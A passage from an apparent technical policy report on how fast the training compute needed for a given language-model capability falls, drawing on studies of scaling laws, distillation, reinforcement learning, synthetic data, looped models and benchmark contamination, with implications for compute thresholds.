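Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used a larger sample of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They excluded reasoning models, which removes one source of disagreement. They measured performance on MMLU-Pro and adjusted the scores so that random guessing earns zero.

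They first looked for the model that scored at least 15 percent with the least training compute. Among models from ten major developers, this was Google's Flan-UL2 in early 2023, at about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. By the end of the period it was Nvidia's Minitron 4B, at about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, a fiftyfold fall. Adding a few obscure models from smaller developers makes the fall nearly 8,000-fold. The period was at most 26 months, so the compute needed fell sixfold per year or slightly more for the major developers, and more than sixtyfold per year with the smaller ones included.

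The compute figure for Minitron 4B also depends on whether it includes training the larger model it was made from. Nvidia cut down a model with 15 billion parameters, then trained the remainder on about 94 billion tokens to imitate the original. The figure of 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP covers only this last step. Training the original on 8 trillion tokens took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, more than Flan-UL2 needed, so if that training is included, Minitron 4B did not use less compute than Flan-UL2. But the lower figure is realistic for a developer who can download a suitable larger model instead of training one.

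To separate the causes of progress, Mertens and colleagues fitted a regression to all 809 models:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = constant + 0.79 × log10(C) + period + developer + remainder

Here p is the score as a fraction and C is training compute. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, which rises by 0.79 when compute increases tenfold. The period term covers improvements that all developers share, and the developer term covers whatever one company does consistently better than others. The remainder is specific to each model.

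Any of these terms can be converted into an equivalent increase in compute by dividing it by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result. The period term was 0.69 higher for models from July 2024 to March 2025 than for models from October 2022 to September 2023, which gives 10^0.88, or about 7.5. Shared progress over about 20 months therefore had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute. This is roughly 3.5-fold per year, close to the estimate based on loss.

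This agreement is weaker than it looks. The period term for late 2023 to mid-2024 was already 0.70, so the regression shows no further shared progress after mid-2024. Later improvements may have come from individual companies, or the periods may be too coarse to show them.

Differences between developers and between models are larger than the shared progress. Microsoft used its compute about 60 times as efficiently as a typical small developer, and DeepSeek 2.3 times as efficiently. Even within one company, a model near the top of the range used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one near the bottom. The model that reaches a given score with the least compute comes from the best developer and is often that developer's most efficient model, so tracking only these models will show a much faster fall in training compute than tracking the average model.

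The same regression gives a very different result for frontier models. The best model in the first period, Llama 2 70B, scored 30 percent, and the best in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 85 percent. This is a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. Extra compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the developer 0.3, while the remainder specific to GPT-4.5 subtracted 1.3. By this accounting, compute explains roughly 80 to 90 percent of the performance of frontier models.

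The share attributed to compute relies on an estimate that GPT-4.5 used 4 × 10^27 FLOP, about 5,000 times as much as Llama 2 70B. OpenAI has not published a figure, and another estimate is about 2 × 10^26. Using this lower estimate with the same coefficient would reduce compute's contribution from 2.9 to 1.9. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the proprietary models whose compute figures came from the same source as the higher estimate, and compute remained the largest factor at the frontier.

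The training compute needed to reach an old score falls even as setting a new record takes more. Companies at the frontier also used better methods, but they increased their compute budgets so much that the effect of the methods looks small by comparison. A developer who only wants to reach last year's score can use the better methods to save compute.

### The best score for a fixed budget

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked what score a developer can reach with a given amount of pre-training compute, after good post-training. They used about 5,000 models from Hugging Face's public leaderboards and tested another 2,400 themselves. For each benchmark they fitted an S-shaped curve of scores against the logarithm of compute, placed so that 98 percent of the models lie on or below it.

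They then checked whether a curve from one period still fitted the next. If newer models could do much more with the same compute, many would score above the old curve. On four of the six benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, science questions and two kinds of reasoning problem, few did. The curve for difficult mathematics kept rising, and the curve for following instructions rose somewhat at first. At 10^24 FLOP, the best attainable scores were about 56 percent on MMLU-Pro, 42 percent on the science benchmark GPQA and 54 percent in mathematics.

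The researchers also tested models released up to March 2026, including Qwen3 and Gemma 3. The old curves still marked the upper limit on most benchmarks. Mathematics was again the main exception, where the improvement came mainly from models with a lot of pre-training compute. They found little change at the low end of compute.

This is hard to reconcile with a 16-fold fall per year, which would shift every curve by more than a factor of ten in compute. The check is not very strict, which partly explains the mismatch. The curves should leave 2 percent of models above them, and the researchers treat an error of up to two percentage points as small, so 4 percent of models, twice the expected share, could lie above a curve without exceeding that limit. The formal comparisons also mostly cover neighbouring three-month periods, which leaves little time for a shift to show.

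The way the leaderboard tests models probably matters more. On the four stable benchmarks, its software compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the possible answers, so the model cannot reason in writing first. In mathematics, the model has to write out a solution. Much of the progress since late 2024 came from reasoning, and comparing answer probabilities will miss most of it. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that DeepSeek trained further, with about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training, scored 61 percent on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, when allowed to reason. Zhang and colleagues put the limit on GPQA at 42 percent for slightly less compute.

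Their results also show that models of a fixed size can improve even when the compute needed for a given score barely falls. For models with 13 billion parameters, the best attainable score rose from 15 to 52 percent on MMLU-Pro over the whole period, and from 3 to 94 percent in mathematics. But the MMLU-Pro score attainable with a given amount of compute barely changed. Developers must therefore have improved models of this size on MMLU-Pro largely by training them on more text, which raises training compute.

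### Methods that pay off only in large training runs

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues extrapolated their trend to a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency over about a decade, though they did not directly observe a gain as large as 10,000-fold. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the inventions behind this gain. They ran ablation experiments, in which researchers remove one modern component from a model, retrain the model and measure how much more compute it needs to reach the same loss.

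Most components reduced compute by less than a factor of two. Together, the modern methods needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM, the leading type of language model before 2017. Multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7 times, so some of the savings overlap. Adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens brings the total to about 76 times. The extrapolated gain is almost 300 times larger than that.

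The models in these experiments were tiny. They had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, so even the largest was more than a hundred times smaller than Qwen3-4B. When the researchers varied the size, they found that the Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, gained a larger advantage over the LSTM as compute increased. Suppose that the avoidable part of the loss is a × C^(−α) for the LSTM and b × C^(−β) for the Transformer, with β greater than α. The factor by which the Transformer saves compute is then proportional to

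C^(1 − α/β)

which keeps growing with C. The researchers call such a gain scale-dependent.

They extrapolated these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, switching from the LSTM to an early Transformer cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between parameters and training tokens, which DeepMind introduced with Chinchilla, cuts it by another factor of 3.7, and everything else by 2.6. Together, these changes reduce it about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold per year since 2012. The first two, whose savings depend on the amount of compute, account for 88 percent of the reduction on a logarithmic scale.

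The largest LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, according to Epoch AI, so the curves extrapolate about five powers of ten beyond the data. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent in each direction, the two algorithmic changes still accounted for most of the gain, but the exact multiples are much less certain. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning Transformers than LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

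From these results, Gundlach and colleagues conclude that large developers have gained much more from new algorithms than small developers have. Most small open-weight models have few parameters but are trained with enough compute to count as large here. Qwen3-4B has only 4 billion parameters, but its training took about 66 times the compute to which the researchers extrapolated. At that level, a model gets the full benefit of the scale-dependent methods.

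The change to the Transformer also cannot explain why the training compute needed for a given score has fallen since 2023, because almost every model in the later studies is already a Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues show that estimated efficiency gains depend heavily on the baseline. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers seems to gain about 63 percent in efficiency per year when compared with an LSTM, but has a constant twofold advantage when compared with an ordinary Transformer.

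Data are a more likely source of recent gains. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han trained models with seven recipes and seven public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, the newer data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and the newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Combining the newest data and recipe reduced it 15-fold over the six years, or about 1.57-fold per year.

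This is the lowest yearly rate, and it comes from controlled experiments. But the largest model in them used almost a hundred thousand times less compute than Qwen3-4B, and the experiments leave out synthetic data, distillation and post-training. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, because they have little room for useless text, while many improvements to model design matter only in larger runs. Their result is best read as the gain from better web text and better basic recipes alone.

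### The rate that matters for a threshold

| Study | Models or methods from | What researchers compared | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | Easy benchmarks, very small training runs | 1.6-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Loss, extrapolated from very small runs | 2.1-fold |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Loss | 3-fold |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress | 2022–2025 | MMLU-Pro, without reasoning models | about 3.5-fold |
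| Ho, Denain and colleagues | up to 2025 | Combined score of frontier models, without distilled ones | 6-fold |
| Mertens and colleagues, cheapest model | 2023–2025 | A low fixed score on MMLU-Pro | about 6-fold, or over 60-fold with small developers |
| Online analysis | 2023–2025 | Fixed scores on the Intelligence Index | 16-fold median, 60-fold average |

The low estimates all leave out something that helps developers catch up, such as post-training, distillation or data chosen for particular tasks. The high estimates include these methods, but they also count gains from tuning to the tests and depend on a few unusual models. The low estimates are too low for setting a threshold, because the rate used there should include every method available to developers. It should still exclude gains from tuning to the tests, since a regulator cares about a model's abilities rather than its scores.

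In Epoch AI's survey, Ho's current best guess is that the total training compute needed, including post-training, falls tenfold per year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. That is three times the rate Ho and colleagues published in 2024, and a reasonable middle value given the studies above. At tenfold per year, developers could reproduce an ability that first took 10^25 FLOP with 10^24 FLOP a year later. At threefold per year, the same reduction would take about two years.

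The rate also differs between abilities. The compute needed for a given mathematics score has fallen quickly, since models can learn to reason through problems and developers can generate practice material. Broad factual knowledge seems to depend much more on pre-training compute. The higher estimates are probably the better guide for dangerous abilities that mainly require reasoning, but for those that require many obscure facts, the fall may be closer to threefold per year or even slower.

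## What lets a small model match an older, larger one?

Small models match older, larger ones mostly because developers train them for longer, on better text and with help from stronger models, and because the models write out long reasoning before they answer. All of these methods reduce the number of parameters needed for a given score, but only some reduce training compute. Training for longer usually increases it, while learning from a stronger model moves some of the computation to that model, and long reasoning moves some to the user's machine.

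### Training a smaller model for longer

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), DeepMind researchers fitted one formula to the losses of more than 400 models of different sizes:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The constant 1.69 is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. The N term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the D term is the extra loss from training on too little text. A developer can therefore make up for having fewer parameters by training on more text.

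DeepMind's Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its limited size adds about 0.08 to its predicted loss and its limited data adds about 0.16, bringing the loss to 1.94. For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, size adds about 0.17 and data about 0.08, bringing the loss to 1.95. The smaller model is almost as good with about a ninth of the parameters, but training it takes about a fifth more compute (7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, compared with 5.9 × 10^23 for Chinchilla).

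Making up for fewer parameters with more training data takes more and more compute as models get smaller. To match Chinchilla exactly, the 8-billion-parameter model would need about 26 trillion tokens and twice Chinchilla's compute. A 4-billion-parameter model would need roughly 1,000 trillion tokens, or about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold. A model with fewer than about 2.9 billion parameters could never match Chinchilla, however much data it was trained on, because its parameter term alone would exceed Chinchilla's parameter and data terms combined.

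Developers accept the additional training compute because small models need less compute to run. For a fixed training budget, training on about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, describes models far above this ratio as deliberately overtrained and lists Meta's Llama 3 8B at about 1,900. At two operations per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model needs 16 billion operations to generate a token, while the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla needs 140 billion. Once users have generated about a trillion tokens, the smaller model has saved more compute than its longer training added.

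The formula's published constants turned out to be slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from a figure in the DeepMind paper and fitted the formula again. The DeepMind researchers confirmed that their fitting software had stopped too early. The corrected version is

L = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366

In this version, Chinchilla has a loss of 1.97 and the 8-billion-parameter model has a loss of 2.02, and no amount of training text would let the smaller model catch up. The smaller model instead matches a model with about 33 billion parameters trained on 20 tokens per parameter, which takes about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. The 8-billion-parameter model has about a quarter as many parameters as that model but took more than five times the compute to train.

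Neither version of the formula is reliable at 15 trillion tokens, because the longest runs used to fit it had about 500 billion, a thirtieth as many. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports a test in which the formula, fitted to small runs, predicted the loss of larger ones less accurately as the difference in compute grew. The close match between 1.95 and 1.94 is therefore only an illustration, but in both versions longer training reduces the number of parameters needed to reach a given loss, not the compute.

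Actual models have done better than the formula suggests. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* rates Qwen3-32B, before post-training, as comparable to Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model has less than half the parameters and was trained on twice as many tokens, so its training took slightly less compute, about 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP against 7.8 × 10^24. With either set of constants, the formula implies that it should be a little worse at predicting text. With the published constants, it would need about 75 trillion tokens to match the older model, and it was trained on 36 trillion. Yet it scored 65.5 percent on MMLU-Pro, against 58.1 for the older model, and was only slightly behind on the easier MMLU. Longer training can't explain all of this, and the most likely reason for the rest is better training text.

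### Better text, some of it written by models

Training on a token takes the same number of operations whether it comes from a chemistry textbook or an advertisement. If developers remove useless text, the model learns more from each operation and uses less of its limited capacity on things that nobody will ask about. Better data therefore reduces both the parameters and the training compute needed to reach a given score. In Patel and Han's experiments, replacing web text from 2019 with web text from 2025 had the same effect as a 12-fold increase in compute.

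Developers can also have a model write the training text. A model can write out the steps between a question and its answer, which web pages often omit, or present one idea as a lesson, an exercise and a solution. Microsoft made this approach well known with its Phi models, which began in 2023 with a small programming model trained partly on textbook-style material from a larger OpenAI model. Microsoft used OpenAI's GPT-4o to generate much of the material for Phi-4, released in December 2024. Epoch AI estimates that this took about a quarter as much compute as Phi-4's pre-training, and considers it a relatively extreme case. Epoch AI leaves such compute out of its estimates of training compute, so they somewhat understate the compute used to develop models trained on synthetic text.

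By 2025, the approach had spread to entire model families. For Qwen3, Alibaba used one of its older models to extract text from PDF documents and another to clean up the result, which yielded trillions of extra tokens. Older Qwen models, including versions specialised for mathematics and programming, then wrote trillions more as textbooks, questions with answers, instructions and code. The team also labelled more than 30 trillion tokens by educational value, subject and safety, and tested different mixtures of data on small models before choosing what to train on.

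If a 72-billion-parameter model generated the text, each trillion tokens would take about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, a sixth of the compute used to train Qwen3-4B. Six trillion tokens would take as much compute as that model's whole pre-training. But Alibaba could use the same text for all eight models in the family, and can use it again for later ones.

It is unclear how much of Qwen3's improvement came from synthetic text, because the filtering, the number of tokens and the training methods changed at the same time.

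### Learning from a stronger model

In ordinary pre-training, a model learns from the one token that actually comes next. Its loss is −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability it gave to that token x. In distillation, a stronger model called the teacher calculates a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the smaller model, called the student, learns to match all of them. For each position in the text, the student's loss is

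L = −Σ p_T(a) × log p_S(a)

The sum covers every possible next token a, where p_T(a) is the teacher's probability for that token and p_S(a) is the student's. If a sentence begins "She poured herself a cup of" and continues with "tea", ordinary training teaches the model only to expect "tea". The student learns much more about the language from the same sentence when its teacher gives 45 percent to "coffee", 40 percent to "tea" and almost nothing to "gravel".

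The general form of the loss includes a temperature, τ, that divides the teacher's and the student's raw scores before they become probabilities. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens count for more. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that the ordinary setting, τ = 1, produced the best students.

A study mostly by researchers at Apple is the most thorough test of when distillation saves compute. They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. A distilled student reached a lower loss than an ordinary model of the same size on the same budget, but only up to a certain budget, which was higher for larger students. With enough text and compute, ordinary training did at least as well, so distillation helps a student learn faster but does not raise the limit of what it can learn.

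How much compute distillation saves also depends on whether the teacher's training has to be counted. Distillation takes less compute if the teacher already exists or the developer will use it for several students or other purposes. If a developer has to train a teacher to make just one student, Busbridge and colleagues recommend using the compute to train the small model directly.

Students in the study got worse as their teachers improved beyond a certain point, because they could no longer imitate the teachers' predictions closely. Researchers call this the capacity gap. The teacher's loss mattered rather than its size, so a smaller teacher trained for longer could work just as well as a larger one.

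Running the teacher can take more compute than training the student. A 32-billion-parameter teacher needs about 64 billion operations to calculate its probabilities for one token, while training a 4-billion-parameter student on them takes 24 billion. Developers can save the probabilities and reuse them for several students, but they need access to them, so the teacher is usually their own model or an open-weight one.

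A simpler form of distillation needs only the teacher's written answers. The developer records the teacher's answers to a set of questions and trains the student to predict them like any other text. DeepSeek used this method after developing its reasoning model R1, which has 671 billion parameters in total and 37 billion active. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company trained six existing Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples from R1, without any reinforcement learning. The table gives the results in percent for the four Qwen students. AIME is an American mathematics competition for high school students, and LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

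| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Student with 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Student with 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student with 14 billion | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student with 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The smallest student solved three times as many competition problems as GPT-4o but did much worse on science questions and programming. The 7-billion-parameter student roughly matched GPT-4o on science questions and beat it on competition problems and programming.

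This training took very little compute. Even if the answers averaged 10,000 tokens each, one pass through them would take the 32-billion-parameter student about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of its pre-training compute. DeepSeek used about 5,000 GPU hours, which it valued at $10,000, to create R1's fine-tuning data. All the R1-specific training and data creation took 147,000 GPU hours, or $294,000, not counting the far more expensive base model.

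DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could learn to reason equally well without a teacher model. It trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science. The trained model scored 47 percent on AIME 2024 and 40 percent on LiveCodeBench, far below the distilled version's 73 and 57 percent.

Alibaba made a similar comparison with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The model had already learned from a larger model's written answers. One copy then continued with reinforcement learning and another with on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answer and the teacher calculates its probabilities for each token along the way. The student adjusts its own probabilities to match. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives these results, again in percent:

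| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written answers only | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | 55.6 | not given |
| Plus reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Plus on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation did better than reinforcement learning on every test, with a tenth of the GPU hours. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning gives the model a single score for a whole answer, while distillation gives it feedback from a teacher model on every token. The student model is also trained on its own answers, including its mistakes, which it would not be if it learned only from the teacher's answers.

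The team also measured the share of AIME problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts. On the 2024 test, reinforcement learning left this share at 90 percent, so it had only made the model more consistent on problems it could already sometimes solve. On-policy distillation raised the share to 93 percent. That is a difference of one problem out of 30, though the 2025 test showed the same pattern.

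The 1,800 hours do not include training the teacher. Alibaba used two teachers for its small models: Qwen3-32B, which took about 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train, and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-235B-A22B, which took about 4.8 × 10^24. Each took three to four times as much compute as the 8-billion-parameter student. Alibaba trained these teachers once and used them for six smaller models. Both are below 10^25 FLOP, so a good teacher need not be above the threshold. Whether a student's total should include its teacher's compute is a legal question discussed later.

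### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

Developers have to create a strong reasoning model before other models can learn from it. Since late 2024, they have done this mainly with reinforcement learning on tasks that software can check. In mathematics, a program compares the model's final answer with the correct one, and in programming, it runs the model's code against a set of tests. Nobody has to write out worked solutions, so developers can generate large amounts of practice.

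DeepSeek first applied this to its base model without showing it any examples of reasoning. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from about 10 percent to 71 percent on AIME 2024 after 8,000 training steps, according to Epoch AI. It also began to check its own work. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that words such as "wait", "verify" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent in its answers.

Epoch AI estimated that this took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. DeepSeek reported 101,000 GPU hours, which would be about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP if the chips ran at half their top speed, or roughly a twentieth of the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP used in pre-training. By either estimate, getting the same improvement from more pre-training would have taken much more compute. Epoch AI makes the same point about OpenAI's o1, which scored 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, compared with 48 percent for GPT-4o. It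 assumes that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o with less than 10 percent more compute, which OpenAI has not confirmed.

Reinforcement learning also works on small models, although distillation works better. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model, which then scored 22 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 8 percent for Alibaba's own post-trained version. DeepSeek chose a model released in August 2024, before o1 came out, so that it could not have learned reasoning from o1's answers on the web.

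Part of the improvement comes from writing much longer answers. On problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024, R1 used an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens and solved 62 percent, while GPT-4o used 711 tokens and solved 25 percent. R1 used fewer than 7,000 tokens on simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest.

More inference compute does little for a model that has not been trained to use it. GPT-4o's score on AIME problems rose only from 9.3 to 13.4 percent when DeepSeek had it answer each problem 64 times and took the most common answer. The attempts were independent, so none could correct errors in another. R1 uses its earlier steps as it continues and can go back to correct apparent errors.

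A reasoning model has to generate its reasoning tokens anew for every answer. An 8-billion-parameter model that writes 9,000 tokens performs about 1.4 × 10^14 operations, as many as GPT-3 would need to write about 400. A small reasoning model can therefore use as much compute per answer as an older model twenty times its size, though it still needs far less memory.

The gain from reasoning varies between models. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis measured two small models on its whole Intelligence Index, with reasoning on and off. Reasoning raised Qwen3.5 27B's score from 37 to 42 and its token use from 25 million to 98 million. It raised Gemma 4 31B's score by seven points and its token use from 7.1 million to 39 million. Users of these models pay for four to six times as many tokens when reasoning is on.

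Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, measured directly how training and inference compute can work together. They asked which model size is best if the developer has a fixed training budget of 6 × N × D operations and the user has a fixed inference budget of 2 × N × k per token, where k is the number of attempts at each question. A smaller model can use the same training budget to read more text and the same inference budget to make more attempts. If the chance of success in one attempt is p, then the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

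1 − (1 − p)^k

For example, a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time has a 75 percent chance of at least one success in 27 attempts, while a model that succeeds 20 percent of the time has only a 36 percent chance in two attempts.

Roberts and colleagues compared models trained with 2.56 × 10^19 FLOP each. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best model trained on close to the usual 20 tokens per parameter had 455 million parameters. The inference budget allowed it about two attempts, and it succeeded on 27 percent of the passages. A model with only 37 million parameters, trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter, could make 27 attempts within the budget and succeeded on 50 percent. Small overtrained models did best on all eight tasks, including the three that the researchers repeated after post-training, where they did best again.

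In this experiment, the parameter count fell twelvefold while both compute budgets stayed the same. But all the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and on some tasks even the winning models succeeded only about 1 percent of the time. A question counted as solved if any attempt was correct. This scoring is realistic for code that the user can test, or for an attacker who can try every answer, but not for a medical question where the user cannot tell which of 27 answers is right.

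It is less certain how far inference compute can replace training compute in general. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses the simple hypothesis that a model with half the training compute performs equally well if it gets twice the inference compute. This cannot hold for every model, since 64 times the inference compute barely helped GPT-4o.

### Designs and devices that make models cheaper to run

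A mixture-of-experts design saves compute but needs more memory. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi, 2026), a study from Meta, found that such models could outperform larger dense models while using a third as many active parameters.

Looped transformers save memory instead of compute. In an ordinary model, each token passes once through a stack of layers. A looped model sends it through some of the same layers several times, so the model does more calculation without storing more parameters. If N_loop parameters are inside the loop and each token goes through it R times, the number of parameters that matters for compute is

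N_unrolled = N + (R − 1) × N_loop

Suppose a model has 4 billion parameters, and 3 billion of them are in a loop that runs four times. It would need as much compute per token as an ordinary 13-billion-parameter model. Training it on 36 trillion tokens would take about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, but its parameters would still fit in 2 GB at 4 bits each. Applying the 6 × N × D formula to the stored parameters would underestimate the training compute by a factor of more than three.

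The benefit of additional passes shrinks quickly. Chen and colleagues describe a looped model as having an effective number of parameters

N_eff = N + κ₁ × N_loop × (1 − e^(−(R−1)/κ₂))

where κ₁ and κ₂ are constants estimated from experiments. As R grows, the last factor approaches 1, so looping can never add more than κ₁ × N_loop. The limit is higher for mixture-of-experts models, since a token can visit different experts on each pass.

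In a test with more than a trillion training tokens, a looped mixture-of-experts model with 1.3 billion parameters matched an ordinary one with 2.9 billion on reasoning benchmarks. Looping halved the memory but left training compute unchanged, and the looped model needed more compute to run.

Looping mostly helps with reasoning. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) reports that in earlier comparisons at equal training compute, looped models were consistently worse at predicting text and recalling facts, but equal or better at reasoning. This makes sense because additional passes give a model more steps to work through a problem but no more room to store facts. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) reports that looped models outperformed larger ordinary ones, but that comparison held the training text constant, not the compute.

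Looped models were mainly a research subject until recently, but Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Mini is a looped transformer, according to Artificial Analysis. If its 5.4 billion active parameters include each looped layer only once, it needs more compute per token than an unlooped model with the same number of active parameters.

Quantisation and better hardware help users without changing how developers train their models. A quantised model performs about as many calculations per token as the original, but it often answers faster because the computer has less data to move.

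Faster hardware probably accounts for only a small part of the catch-up. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson assume that the amount of computation a dollar buys grows about 1.4-fold per year, but even the slowest estimate they cite for the fall in the price of running a model at a given level of performance is ninefold per year. Some of that fall comes from competition between sellers, but most of the rest must come from better models and software. New hardware matters more when it raises a memory limit, as Nvidia's RTX 5090 did for models of 30 to 40 billion parameters.

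### Where each method puts the cost

Developers usually combine these methods, so a small model's score can depend on most of them. For example, Alibaba pre-trained DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student with about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The student then learned from a teacher whose training used about the same amount of compute, and it writes thousands of tokens per answer. A threshold based on the model's own training compute would not count the teacher's compute or any of the inference compute. The table shows how each method changes the compute needed to reach a given score.

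| Method | Parameters | Model's own training compute | Compute of teachers and other models | Inference compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer training | Fewer | Usually more | None | Less |
| Filtered text | Fewer | Less | Some, for labelling | Less |
| Synthetic text | Fewer | Less | Moderate to high, reusable | Less |
| Distillation on probabilities | Fewer | Less, up to a limit | High: training the teacher and running it on every token | Less |
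| Distillation on written answers | Fewer | Less | High for the first student, very low for others | More if the answers contain long reasoning |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Fewer | Less, since it replaces much more pre-training | Little | More, because answers get longer |
| Longer reasoning or more attempts | Fewer | Less | None | More |
| Mixture-of-experts | More in total, fewer active | Less | None | Less |
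| Looped layers | Fewer | About the same for reasoning, more for knowledge | None | More |
| Quantisation | Same number in less memory | Same | None | About the same |
| Better consumer hardware | Larger models fit | Same | None | Same, but faster or cheaper |

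## Does an equal benchmark score mean equal ability?

Two models with the same score on one benchmark can score very differently on another. In Epoch AI's data, Tencent's Hunyuan-4B matched the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond but scored 25 points lower on MMLU-Pro. Small models tend to come closest to larger ones in mathematics and short reasoning problems, and they are furthest behind in recalling facts. There is less evidence on long tasks, and it is less consistent. Open-weight models also look a few months closer to the frontier on public benchmarks than on private ones.

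Part of Hunyuan-4B's mismatch comes from mixing two versions of the model. Tencent measured the GPQA Diamond score after post-training and the MMLU-Pro score before it. Three other models from Epoch AI's data make a fairer comparison:

| Model | Parameters | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro | LM Arena rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | not published | 49 | 74 | 1,343 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (November 2024) | 33 billion | 56 | 65 | 1,169 |
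| Gemma 3 27B (March 2025) | 27 billion | 43 | 67 | 1,363 |

Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview was ahead of GPT-4o on difficult science questions and behind it on the broader MMLU-Pro. LM Arena's ratings use the same scale as chess ratings, where a lead of d points corresponds to an expected win rate of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

GPT-4o's 174-point lead in user rating means users would prefer its answer to QwQ-32B-Preview's about 73 percent of the time. Gemma 3 27B has the lowest science score of the three but the highest user rating. Depending on the measure, a small model either had overtaken GPT-4o within ten months or was still well behind it.

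An average over many tests is better evidence of equal ability than a single benchmark. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that models tend to improve on many benchmarks at once, so a single dimension of general capability accounts for most of the differences in scores. A small model that matches a larger one on a broad index is therefore probably similar in most respects. But equal averages can hide a weakness common to most small models, especially if few of the tests measure it.

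### How training data can raise a score

A score can overstate ability because of contamination or tuning, which *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes. Contamination means the benchmark's own questions are in the training data, so the model may recall an answer instead of working it out. Tuning means the developer trains the model on similar questions or on the answer format, or guesses what the grader rewards, without using the test questions themselves. A tuned model learns something, but the skill may not extend much beyond the test.

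Contamination is often accidental, because people post test questions online and developers train on web pages. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched one widely used collection of web text and classed 28 percent of MMLU's questions and 16 percent of MMLU-Pro's as contaminated. Tuning can also happen in good faith, because when many developers try to improve on the same benchmark, they end up keeping the methods that suit it (*Measuring what Matters*, 2025). Some tuning is more deliberate. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that a developer can easily raise a public score by building reinforcement learning tasks that closely resemble the benchmark.

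All of this affects large models too, so it exaggerates the catch-up only if small models gain more from it. They probably do, because every measured lag compares an older large model with a newer small one. Before the small model is trained, the test questions have had longer to spread across the web, and developers have had longer to tune models to them.

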